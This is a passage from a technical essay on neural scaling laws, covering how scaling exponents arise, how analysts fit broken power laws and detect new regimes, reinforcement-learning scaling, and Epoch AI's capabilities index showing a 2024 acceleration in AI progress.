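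Their proposed explanation is that standard transformers waste a growing share of their depth. In a deep stack the running list becomes large, so each block changes it by a smaller proportion. Also, early in training a network learns simple patterns that may not need all its blocks. Larger budgets call for deeper models, so both kinds of waste would increase with scale. In support of this, the boundary operator gave only a one-off gain when the team made models wider but not deeper.

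Whether a small change in the scaling exponent counts as a new slope depends partly on how far one extrapolates. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.089 to a transformer with an early recipe and 0.093 to a modern one, and treated the difference as negligible. The difference is about 4.5%, almost as large as the 5% that Chen and colleagues present as a main result. It multiplies effective compute by 1.2 over a hundredfold increase in actual compute and by about 1.9 over a millionfold increase.

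### Choosing the data

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, argued that choosing training examples well could make error fall faster than a power law. They analysed a simple classifier whose error falls in inverse proportion to the number of randomly chosen examples. Many examples are redundant, so they discarded the easy ones. If they always kept the same fraction, the error fell exponentially at first and then returned to the old power law, so the improvement was a one-off gain. To keep the error falling faster than the power law, they had to discard a larger share as the collection grew. They saw signs of the same effect in image-recognition networks.

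Sorscher et al.'s curves count only the examples kept, so their method needs an ever larger pool to select from and a reliable way to rank it. With little data, keeping the hardest examples did worse than choosing at random, so the curves cross. A reply, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), argued that ranking examples by a score generally fails once 70% or more of the data is discarded, which matters because Sorscher et al.'s method relies on heavy pruning.

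Language models provide a real case of crossing curves. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, with many passes over the data. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. Adding documents whose words were in random order even improved the 330-million-parameter model. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had found a milder version of this in models of images and text, where keeping only the top 10% of the data worked well in short training runs but lost its advantage in longer ones.

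Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their archive could outperform training on the text kept by one standard filter once compute reaches about 10^30 FLOP. That is at least 10,000 times the compute used to train most of the Claude models released in 2026, so filtering makes sense for now. The result also applies to a fixed pool of text that models are trained on repeatedly, and strict filters leave little text to repeat.

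Filtering data can also flatten a slope. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the researchers filtered out material on a subject they wanted models not to learn. The exponent for loss on that subject fell, so as the filtered models were scaled up, an unfiltered model could match them with an ever smaller fraction of their compute.

### Data gains and model gains

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the progress due to better data with the progress due to better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe and a public dataset, and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. The effects were mostly independent, and a model that added them together explained 88% of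 the variation in scores.

The researchers couldn't compare the models by loss, because the models had trained on different kinds of text. They used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, mostly multiple-choice. This may favour improvements in data, since the developers of recent datasets choose text partly by whether it improves a model's measured performance.

The bigger limitation is scale. Chinchilla used about 60,000 times as much compute, and a multiplier measured at one budget doesn't show the slope. Patel and Han think the data gains might matter less for larger models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one may have enough to tolerate it, which fits Mohri's results. They also argue that better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, and a test at 10^19 FLOP can't measure that benefit. Their oldest recipe,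 GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the 3.7 figure leaves out the switch to transformers, the design change with the largest measured effect on the exponent. Their result is good evidence about small models, but it doesn't settle which source matters more at the frontier.

### Why exponents take the values they do

Most theories trace the exponent to the data. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose that a network learns discrete skills in order of how often they are useful. If the usefulness of the j-th most common skill is proportional to j^(−(a+1)), the combined usefulness of the skills a network still lacks after learning the first n is proportional to n^(−a). If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss follows a power law with exponent a. A design that learns twice as many skills per parameter lowers the coefficient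 k without changing the exponent, which would explain why one-off gains are so common. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

Another theory treats the data as points on a surface with many dimensions. Each extra dimension makes the surface harder to cover with examples, so the exponent is smaller. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives both theories from one model. In that model, the data form either separate clusters, which act like skills, or a single connected surface.

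*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also starts from patterns that range from common to rare, but it accounts for the training process too. If the frequency of the j-th pattern is proportional to j^(−a), the exponent for data is (a − 1)/a, or 1/3 when a is 1.5 and 1/2 when a is 2. The exponent for compute is the data exponent divided by b, where b measures how strongly training favours common patterns. The paper's experiments on artificial data gave a b of about 2. The formula implies that a developer could steepen the curve by pruning rare patterns or by making training favour common patterns less strongly, but the paper leaves both ideas to future work. Pruning would not help a model predict rare patterns that still appear in the test text.

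These theories explain the shape of the curve better than the numbers in it. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the power law from the statistics of word frequency and vocabulary growth, but lists the exponents' values among the things a full theory would still have to explain.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest towards predicting the value of the data exponent. It uses two statistics of the text. The correlation between tokens falls with the distance n between them as n^(−c), and the uncertainty about the next token falls with n tokens of context as n^(−h). With P tokens of training data, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2c)). The uncertainty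 remaining at that distance gives a data exponent of h/(2c), with no free parameters. The prediction closely matched the measured slopes for two transformer designs, on a set of simple stories and on Wikipedia articles.

In this theory, the text alone sets the exponent, as long as the network quickly learns whatever lies within its detectable range. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks not to meet this condition. The theory also assumes ample model size and compute, so it doesn't rule out the changes Chen and colleagues found in how efficiently a network learns with limited compute.

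## How a new scaling regime is identified

A scaling regime is a range of scale over which one fitted law holds, with one exponent. A break is the point where the slope changes. Claiming a new regime therefore means claiming that the exponent γ has changed, but a line on a chart can steepen for other reasons.

### Slopes against compute and against time

Suppose the reducible loss R follows k·C^(−γ) and a developer multiplies compute by g every year. After t years,

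ln R = constant − (γ ln g)·t.

The slope is γ against compute and γ ln g against time, where g is the factor by which compute grows each year. If γ is 0.05 and compute grows fourfold a year, ln R falls by 0.069 a year. If compute starts growing sixteenfold a year, ln R falls by 0.139 a year. The slope against time doubles because 16 is 4 squared, but the scaling law is the same.

Better methods act like extra compute. If they multiply effective compute by m each year, the slope against time becomes γ(ln g + ln m). The same doubling can then come from an increase in γ, g or m.

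| What changes | γ | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 4× | none | 6.7% |
| Spending speeds up | 0.05 | 16× | none | 12.9% |
| Methods improve | 0.05 | 4× | 4× | 12.9% |
| The exponent rises | 0.10 | 4× | none | 12.9% |

A real break can also be invisible on a chart against time. If γ doubles just as compute growth slows from sixteenfold to fourfold a year, the two changes cancel out and the trend looks the same.

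Plotting loss against compute corrects for faster spending but not for better methods. In the third row, compute and efficiency grow together, so the losses of successive models fall as C^(−0.10), even though every method has an exponent of 0.05. To isolate the exponent, a developer has to train models at several scales using the same method. Outsiders usually see only one or two finished models per generation, each made with a different method.

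The choice of vertical axis also affects whether progress appears to speed up. Returns diminish under a fixed scaling law, so if total loss fell in a straight line over several years, the logarithm of the reducible loss would already be falling at an increasing rate.

### Smoothly broken power laws

For curves plotted against scale, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed a formula that astrophysicists commonly use. With one break it is

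y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, and x is compute, data or model size. The constant a is the floor, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the first slope. The break is at d, c₁ is the change in slope, and f is the width of the transition.

When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the formula reduces to an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the bracket contributes (x/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. In between, the slope is c₀ + c₁·u/(1 + u), where u = (x/d)^(1/f). The transition goes from 9% to 91% complete over a hundredfold increase in x when f is 1, and over a ten-thousandfold increase when f is 2, which would make the break hard to locate even with perfect data.

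"Broken power law" can also refer to a formula that can't describe a steepening curve. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses the term for a floor plus two separate power laws in compute. If both power-law terms are positive, the one with the larger exponent shrinks faster and the other comes to dominate, so the curve can only flatten as compute grows. In Caballero's formula, c₁ can be positive or negative, so the curve can bend either way.

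Caballero and colleagues point out that their formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough segments, so a close fit is poor evidence for a break. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest setting aside the few points at the largest scale, fitting the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keeping the number that best predicts the points set aside. Each fit starts with a grid search over the constants, followed by a least-squares search from the best grid point.

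The broken power law extrapolated better than four simpler formulas on 69% of the image-classification tasks tested and 75% of the language tasks. Its advantage was smaller for ordinary language-model loss, the quantity that matters most here. On five curves of that loss against dataset size, it gave the best extrapolation on three, and a single power law with a floor was not far behind on most of them.

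An experiment on arithmetic shows the limit of predicting a new scaling regime by fitting a curve. Researchers trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. The error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the steeper part only when the fit included points at 720 examples or more. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed points at about 415. A sharp break barely affects the data below it, so an analyst can't forecast one from smaller runs and needs several points beyond it to measure the new slope.

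### Fitting two straight lines to a trend in time

For trends in time, analysts often use a simpler formula:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ).

Until the date τ, the last term is zero and the slope is b. Afterwards the slope is b + c. The two lines meet at τ, so the formula cannot represent a sudden jump. For each τ, ordinary least squares gives a, b and c. The analyst repeats the fit for many values of τ and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. The slope ratio is (b + c)/b, which is 7.1 in Cotra and Denain's fit to OpenAI's losses.

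An invented example shows how the method can mislead. Six models come out a year apart, with losses of 1.00, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.84. The true trend is a steady fall of 0.02 a year, plus a one-off drop of 0.06 just before the last model. Every row in this table fits all six points exactly.

| Explanation | Slope after the change | Slope ratio | Predicted loss at year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
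| One-off drop | 0.02 a year | 1 | 0.82 |
| Break at year 4 | 0.08 a year | 4 | 0.76 |
| Break at year 4.5 | 0.14 a year | 7 | 0.70 |
| Break at year 4.75 | 0.26 a year | 13 | 0.58 |

The data are consistent with ratios as different as 1 and 13, and changing τ alone changes the estimated ratio from 4 to 13.

A seventh model rules out most of these rows but doesn't remove the illusion. Suppose its loss is 0.83 at year 5.5, exactly on the true trend. The best two-segment fit now puts the break at year 3.9, with a slope ratio of 3.1, and accounts for 99% of the variance, compared with 92% for a single straight line.

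Analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to decide whether a break is worth adding. For n points, k fitted constants and a sum of squared errors S, the BIC is n ln(S/n) + k ln n, and a lower value is better. In this example, the broken line's BIC is about 11 points lower than the straight line's, a difference that statisticians conventionally call very strong evidence. A line with one downward step would fit the seven points exactly, but an analyst who compares only a straight line with a broken one would not test it.

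Fitting several curve shapes to the same data helps test whether a new scaling regime has begun. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lists seven. They include a single straight line, a line with a break chosen by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and curves that accelerate without a break, such as a quadratic and an exponential. Another shape uses separate lines for reasoning models and other models, which allows a jump in level as well as a change of slope.

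Even when the slope changes, the date may be uncertain. METR's time-horizon trend tracks the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion of it, gives a median break date of about April 2024. The 95th percentile is only weeks later, but the 5th percentile is the start of 2023. The median date falls before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, so that release could not have started the faster trend.

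Short segments also give imprecise slopes. If each loss has a random error of 0.01, five models spread over four years determine the slope to within about 0.003 a year. With three models spread over half a year, the uncertainty is about 0.028 a year, which is larger than the original slope in the example. Errors in both slopes affect their ratio, which becomes unstable if the earlier slope is close to zero.

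### Where false slopes come from

Curves plotted against compute can also be misread. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling studies, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) explain that studies use different equations, training set-ups and fitting methods, and that each of these choices can change the conclusion.

One problem is the fitting window, the range of runs included in the fit. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers on random walks through networks of points, on simplified language and on real text, and also refitted the Chinchilla data. In nearly all cases the fitted constants depended noticeably on the window, and the researchers usually had to trim the range of compute by hand.

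The paper's confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty from the choice of runs. The researchers calculated them by keeping the same runs, randomly flipping the signs of the fitting errors, and refitting the curve thousands of times. This shows how noise affects the answer for one set of runs, but not how the answer would change with a different set. They acknowledge this gap and leave a full analysis for later.

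In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) trained language models whose units pass on-or-off pulses instead of graded values. They used four compute budgets, from 3 × 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Their estimate of the allocation exponent was 0.454 with two budgets, 0.537 with three and 0.556 with all four. Repeating runs with different random seeds changed the estimate by less than 0.01, so an error bar based on seeds alone would have missed most of the uncertainty.

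*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* identifies biases in IsoFLOP parabolas that appear even in synthetic data with no noise, so more runs would not remove them.

#### The assumed irreducible loss

Leaving irreducible loss out of the fit makes the slope too shallow, while setting it too high makes the slope too steep. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted loss against model size for six models in the public Pythia series, with and without a term for irreducible loss. Leaving out the term cut the exponent by nearly half and made the squared error almost ten times larger.

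Few studies can estimate the floor precisely. Saunders and colleagues put it at 2.6 to 2.8 nats, using 19 runs and a formula with five constants, and they warn that such a fit is degenerate. Much of that range is too high to be the entropy of the text, since an ordinary transformer they trained on the same data reached about 2.67. The choice of floor strongly affects the slope. Their best loss was 3.06 at 10^19 FLOP, and a later run at 10^20 FLOP reached 2.76. The exponent between those two points is 0.46 with a floor of 2.6 and 0.14 with a floor of 2.0.

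An analyst can estimate the exponent without choosing a floor by working with differences between losses. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses a method of this kind to get starting values for its fits. Subtracting one loss from the next cancels the floor, and if the budgets are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the ratio of successive drops gives the exponent. The refitted Chinchilla law gives losses of 1.974, 1.921 and 1.886 at 1, 10 and 100 times Chinchilla's compute. The second drop, 0.035, is 0.66 times the first, 0.053. Since 0.66 is 10^(−0.18), the exponent is 0.18.

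An exponent estimated from three losses is sensitive to noise. Saunders and colleagues found run-to-run variation of up to 0.003 nats. If each of the three losses had a random error of that size, the estimated exponent would typically fall between 0.11 and 0.26, so three points can't show whether the exponent has changed by half.

#### Settings that don't scale

A scaling law is meant to describe the best loss at each size. If the training settings suit some sizes better than others, the fitted slope partly reflects those settings. Suppose the true exponent is 0.05, but a fixed learning rate adds an extra 2% to the reducible loss with every tenfold increase in compute. The measured exponent is then 0.041. If the settings handicap small models instead, by the same amount per tenfold change, the measured exponent is 0.059. Correcting a badly scaled setting between two generations of models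 can look like a break in the scaling law.

In Porian and colleagues' work on Kaplan's rule, better settings for small models changed the allocation exponent substantially. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that perfect tuning at each size might remove the power law in model size altogether, because small models often fail to learn things they could in principle represent. Their random-walk results depended on a careful search over settings, but their language results seemed less dependent on one.

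#### Exponents that drift

Real curves may not have a single exponent at feasible scales. Training text mixes subjects that models learn at different speeds, and as a model improves, the slower subjects make up a growing share of the remaining loss. For instance, if half the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.10 and half with an exponent of 0.04, the overall exponent starts at 0.070, the average of the two. After a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, the slower part makes up 63% of the remaining reducible loss, and the overall exponent is 0.062. A mixture like this always flattens the curve, so it can't cause a steepening, though it can hide a small one.

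In a related result, Zhao and Ren prove that the allocation exponent drifts at a rate that depends on how much the exponents within the mixture vary. They separate this real drift from the false drift that appears when developers leave the training settings fixed. They also explain that small experiments rarely reveal the true shape because two power laws with similar exponents look almost identical over a narrow range of scales, so a little noise can change the fitted combination completely and ruin the extrapolation. On the Chinchilla runs, small pilot experiments gave an allocation exponent of 0.67. Zhao and Ren's corrections lowered it to 0.56 and then 0.53, close to the 0.51 that Besiroglu and colleagues found with the full data.

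### Predicting a larger run in advance

The strongest check is to forecast the loss of a run that was not used in the fit. The analyst fits the law to small runs, then fixes every choice, including the window, the floor and the break, so that none can be adjusted to suit the result. The analyst records the expected loss before training a larger model with the same method. To test for a new regime, the analyst forecasts the loss from both the old law and the new one, at a scale where the two forecasts differ by more than the noise.

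That requirement is harder to meet when the change in exponent is small. Starting from Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.157 and an exponent of 0.18, doubling the exponent would lower the loss by an extra 0.035 nats after a tenfold increase in compute. Raising the exponent by only 5%, the improvement Chen and colleagues reported, would lower it by an extra 0.002 nats, a difference that run-to-run variation could hide.

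Saunders and colleagues carried out this check on their spiking models. Their fit used runs of up to 10^19 FLOP and predicted a loss of 2.74 nats at 10^20. They then trained a 2.44-billion-parameter model on 7.1 billion tokens, which reached 2.76. The loss fell by 0.30 over this last tenfold increase in compute, against a predicted 0.32, so the forecast overestimated the improvement by about 6%. This is good evidence against a sharp break in that range, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because a plain power law with no floor, fitted to the same four best losses, predicts 2.70, which is only slightly worse. The test was also a single run, at far less compute than any frontier model uses.

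Researchers can also check for a steeper curve by training a second design at every compute budget. Saunders and colleagues compared their spiking models with a non-spiking version of the same network, and the spiking models' extra loss fell from 0.34 to 0.23 nats as compute grew. A shrinking gap doesn't prove a steeper slope, because two curves with the same exponent also converge as they approach the loss floor. A better measure is the compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the spiking model needs to match the non-spiking model's loss. Interpolation between the published losses gives a multiplier of about 6.7 at the smallest budget and about 4.2 at 3 × 10^18 FLOP. This points to a steeper curve for the spiking model, but how steep is uncertain. A second table in the paper gives lower spiking losses at the two middle budgets, and with those figures the multiplier falls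 only from 5.3 to 4.3.

### Checking the whole training run

A forecast of the final loss can fail only when training ends, which may be months after it began. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, extend the forecast to every point along the way. They build on earlier work showing that the loss curves of small and large models have the same shape once they are rescaled. Call that shape Φ(x), where x is the fraction of training completed and Φ is 1 at the end. The loss at that point is

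L(x) = (1 − Φ(x))·O + Φ(x)·(E + K/C^γ),

where O is a fitted offset and C is the compute planned for the whole run. At any fixed x, everything except C is constant. The losses of different models halfway through training therefore follow a power law with the same exponent as their final losses, and only the height and the floor differ. In the team's main experiment that exponent was 0.091.

Bu and colleagues used models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to forecast the loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model, with an error below 0.5% throughout. They got this accuracy partly by ignoring an initial stretch of training, when the loss behaves differently, and by fitting an offset. Without these two steps, the average error rose from 0.16% to 1.06%.

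If the method holds at larger scales, a developer could notice an unexpected loss well before the end of a run. The method could also help avoid the false slope that comes from plotting half-trained models, whose learning rates are still high, alongside finished ones.

The forecast works only if all the models have the same number of tokens per parameter and the same shape of learning-rate schedule, and if the peak learning rate and weight decay shrink with the square root of the number of training steps. A departure from the predicted curve could mean that one of these conditions was not met, rather than that the exponent has changed.

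The reported accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds. For a model like Chinchilla, whose loss is mostly irreducible, an error of 0.5% in total loss is about 6% of the reducible loss. Successive checkpoints of one run are not independent tests, because a run that is ahead of the forecast at one checkpoint will probably be ahead at the next. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so the 7-billion-parameter model used only about 2.8 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The spiking study made a less detailed forecast, but over a tenfold increase in compute.

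## Reinforcement learning as a second way to turn compute into ability

A developer can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, through reinforcement learning or by letting it use more compute to reason before it answers. Developers began scaling up both in 2024, and capability trends steepened while pretraining loss kept falling slowly.

### Training on tasks with checkable answers

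Reinforcement learning is easiest to scale where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 48 problems, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning before each solution. The training program scored every solution, subtracted the average score for that problem, and made solutions above the average more probable and those below it less probable.

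Suppose a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A fixed set of problems becomes less useful as the model improves, because more of them are either too easy or still out of reach.

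The second use of compute comes after training. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 100 times as much compute as writing a 100-token answer. With the extra tokens, the model can break a problem into steps, check them and abandon an approach that fails. The developer runs reinforcement learning once, but longer reasoning uses extra compute on every question.

### The shape of the returns

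OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 with two charts of accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against reinforcement learning compute and the other against reasoning compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis. In both charts, the points lay close to a straight line. A hundredfold increase in reasoning compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. The line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep, so the same improvement would take about ten thousand times the compute.

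Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so these lines have to bend. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the pass rate, the average share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

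| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of possible gain, B = 0.5 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

Near the midpoint, the share is about 1/2 + (B/4) × ln(C/C_mid), a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so the pass rate there rises with slope (A − R₀) × B/4. A high ceiling with a small B can give the same slope as a low ceiling with a large B, so a straight stretch doesn't show where the gains will stop. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both the straight line and the full curve to reinforcement learning runs, and each explained more than 99% of the variation on average. The plateau usually appears only late in training, at more compute than most researchers can afford. Extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less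 reliable in coding and planning.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). They first tested individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. To check the recipe, they reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, fitted the curve to the first half of each run and predicted the rest.

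The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the second half. This is good evidence that a stable recipe behaves predictably, but the forecast covers only a doubling of compute. Three repeat runs gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02.

The ceiling depended on the recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in the early tests. Allowing 32,000 tokens of output instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling, and larger batches had a similar effect. A developer who compared output lengths or batch sizes in short runs would choose the wrong one, as with the crossing pretraining curves. The size of each effect is less certain. When the team removed the precision fix from the finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well.

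The formula holds the pretrained model and the training problems fixed, so A is a ceiling for one set-up. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. Developers can also write new problems. Khatri and colleagues leave it to later work to find a single law covering pretraining compute, model size and the supply of problems.

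Reinforcement learning compute could grow quickly at first because it started small. Khatri and colleagues put the compute used for reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between o1 and its successor o3. Starting from 3.75%, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about a third, but a second tenfold increase would more than triple the total. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the compute budget, it can't keep growing much faster than the budget does.

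### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

To see whether the new uses of compute changed the overall trend, analysts need a measure that works for both weak and strong models. A single benchmark stops being informative once models score close to 100%. Epoch AI combined nearly 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a statistical model like those that score exams in which candidates answered different questions. The expected score of an AI model on a benchmark is

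score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the AI model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch fits all three jointly to the known scores. It can compare two AI models that share no benchmark, as long as the results of other models link them.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an index of 130 would score 12%, one at 140 would score 50%, and one at 150 would score 88%. Going from 160 to 170 would add less than two points, so measuring the index at that level requires harder benchmarks.

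Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on its scale, and requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. The units are arbitrary, but Epoch intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Whether it is depends on the assumed curve, because a different curve could stretch part of the scale relative to the rest and so create or hide a change in slope. Developers can also tune models to popular benchmarks, which makes them look more capable than they are.

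### The break in 2024

Epoch AI calculated the index for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 results that set a new record. It then fitted two connected straight segments to those results, and the best fit had them meeting on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.85.

The ratio's 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The broken line's BIC was 3.4 points lower than the straight line's, which is moderate evidence for the broken line. Epoch did not compare the broken line with a smoothly accelerating curve. A similar fit to METR's time horizons gave a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

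In April 2026 Epoch AI tested more curve shapes on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data, judged it mainly by how well it predicted the next six months, then added newer data and repeated the test.

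Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML V2. On the other three, the best predictor was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, but Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change in the trend.

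The jump in scores may explain why the estimated break in the ECI came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Because the two fitted segments have to meet, the steeper one has to start before the jump to reach the higher scores after it. The jump was large, with o1 scoring 142.7 in December 2024 in later figures from Epoch AI, when the best non-reasoning model scored 135.2. From September 2024, the highest score overall rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

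The evidence comes largely from programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The three accelerating measures aren't independent either, since the ECI also includes mathematics benchmarks. Together they are strong evidence that progress has sped up on checkable technical work, but weaker evidence about other tasks.

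### What the "wall" reports had right

In late 2024, journalists were reporting that scaling had hit a wall, even as the record was rising faster. OpenAI had trained a large model known as Orion but had not released it, and Anthropic had not released Claude 3.5 Opus. The newsletter Understanding AI argued that these models were probably not that impressive, because the companies would otherwise have sold them. OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for access to its most powerful version of o1, which suggested to the newsletter that customers would also pay for a dramatically better large model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end".

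The loss figures published two years later support part of this account. OpenAI's loss fell by only 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain. Orion, released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, had a loss of 0.876, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4 two years earlier. 机器之心 lists the same loss, 0.279, for three successive Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so its figure can't be compared with OpenAI's.

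But pretraining was still working. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 the loss fell by about 0.017 a year, not far below OpenAI's average for the whole period. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also takes OpenAI's figures as evidence against a plateau. GPT-4.5 scored almost 9 points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI, which is more than a year of progress at the pace of non-reasoning models. Because returns diminish, a disappointing new model doesn't show that the scaling law has failed.

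The reports' larger mistake was to treat pretraining as a proxy for AI progress in general. In December 2026, Kaplan argued against basing limits on loss alone and illustrated this mistake by comparing OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The table adds Epoch's own scores.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI | Epoch's ECI |
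|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's version and 18 points higher on Epoch's. At 6 points a year, non-reasoning models would need about three years to gain 18 points, but o3 came out only 11 months after GPT-4o. Its loss is 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, which explains very little of the gain. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's version. At that rate, a drop of 0.002 would add less than one point.

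In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. The comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning, because o3 had both. The Claude models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The three Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5, and the biggest increase came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model with an extended reasoning mode.

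OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, scored 150 with less training compute than GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch suggests that OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 more of the later training because that would have taken many experiments, which cost more on a larger model, and a lot of new high-quality data. OpenAI was also short of time because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding. Pretraining loss can therefore fall slowly for a while because a company is putting its effort elsewhere, even if the scaling law still holds.

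### Agents that improve while they work

A cleaner way to study compute at the time of use is to keep the trained model fixed and vary how long it works. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) did this with five AI agents, models that can run programs and act over many steps. Its 134 tasks covered scientific research, software engineering, optimisation, professional work, formal proofs and games. Human experts' recorded effort averaged 57.2 hours per task. Each agent attempted each task three times, working for 12 hours each time.

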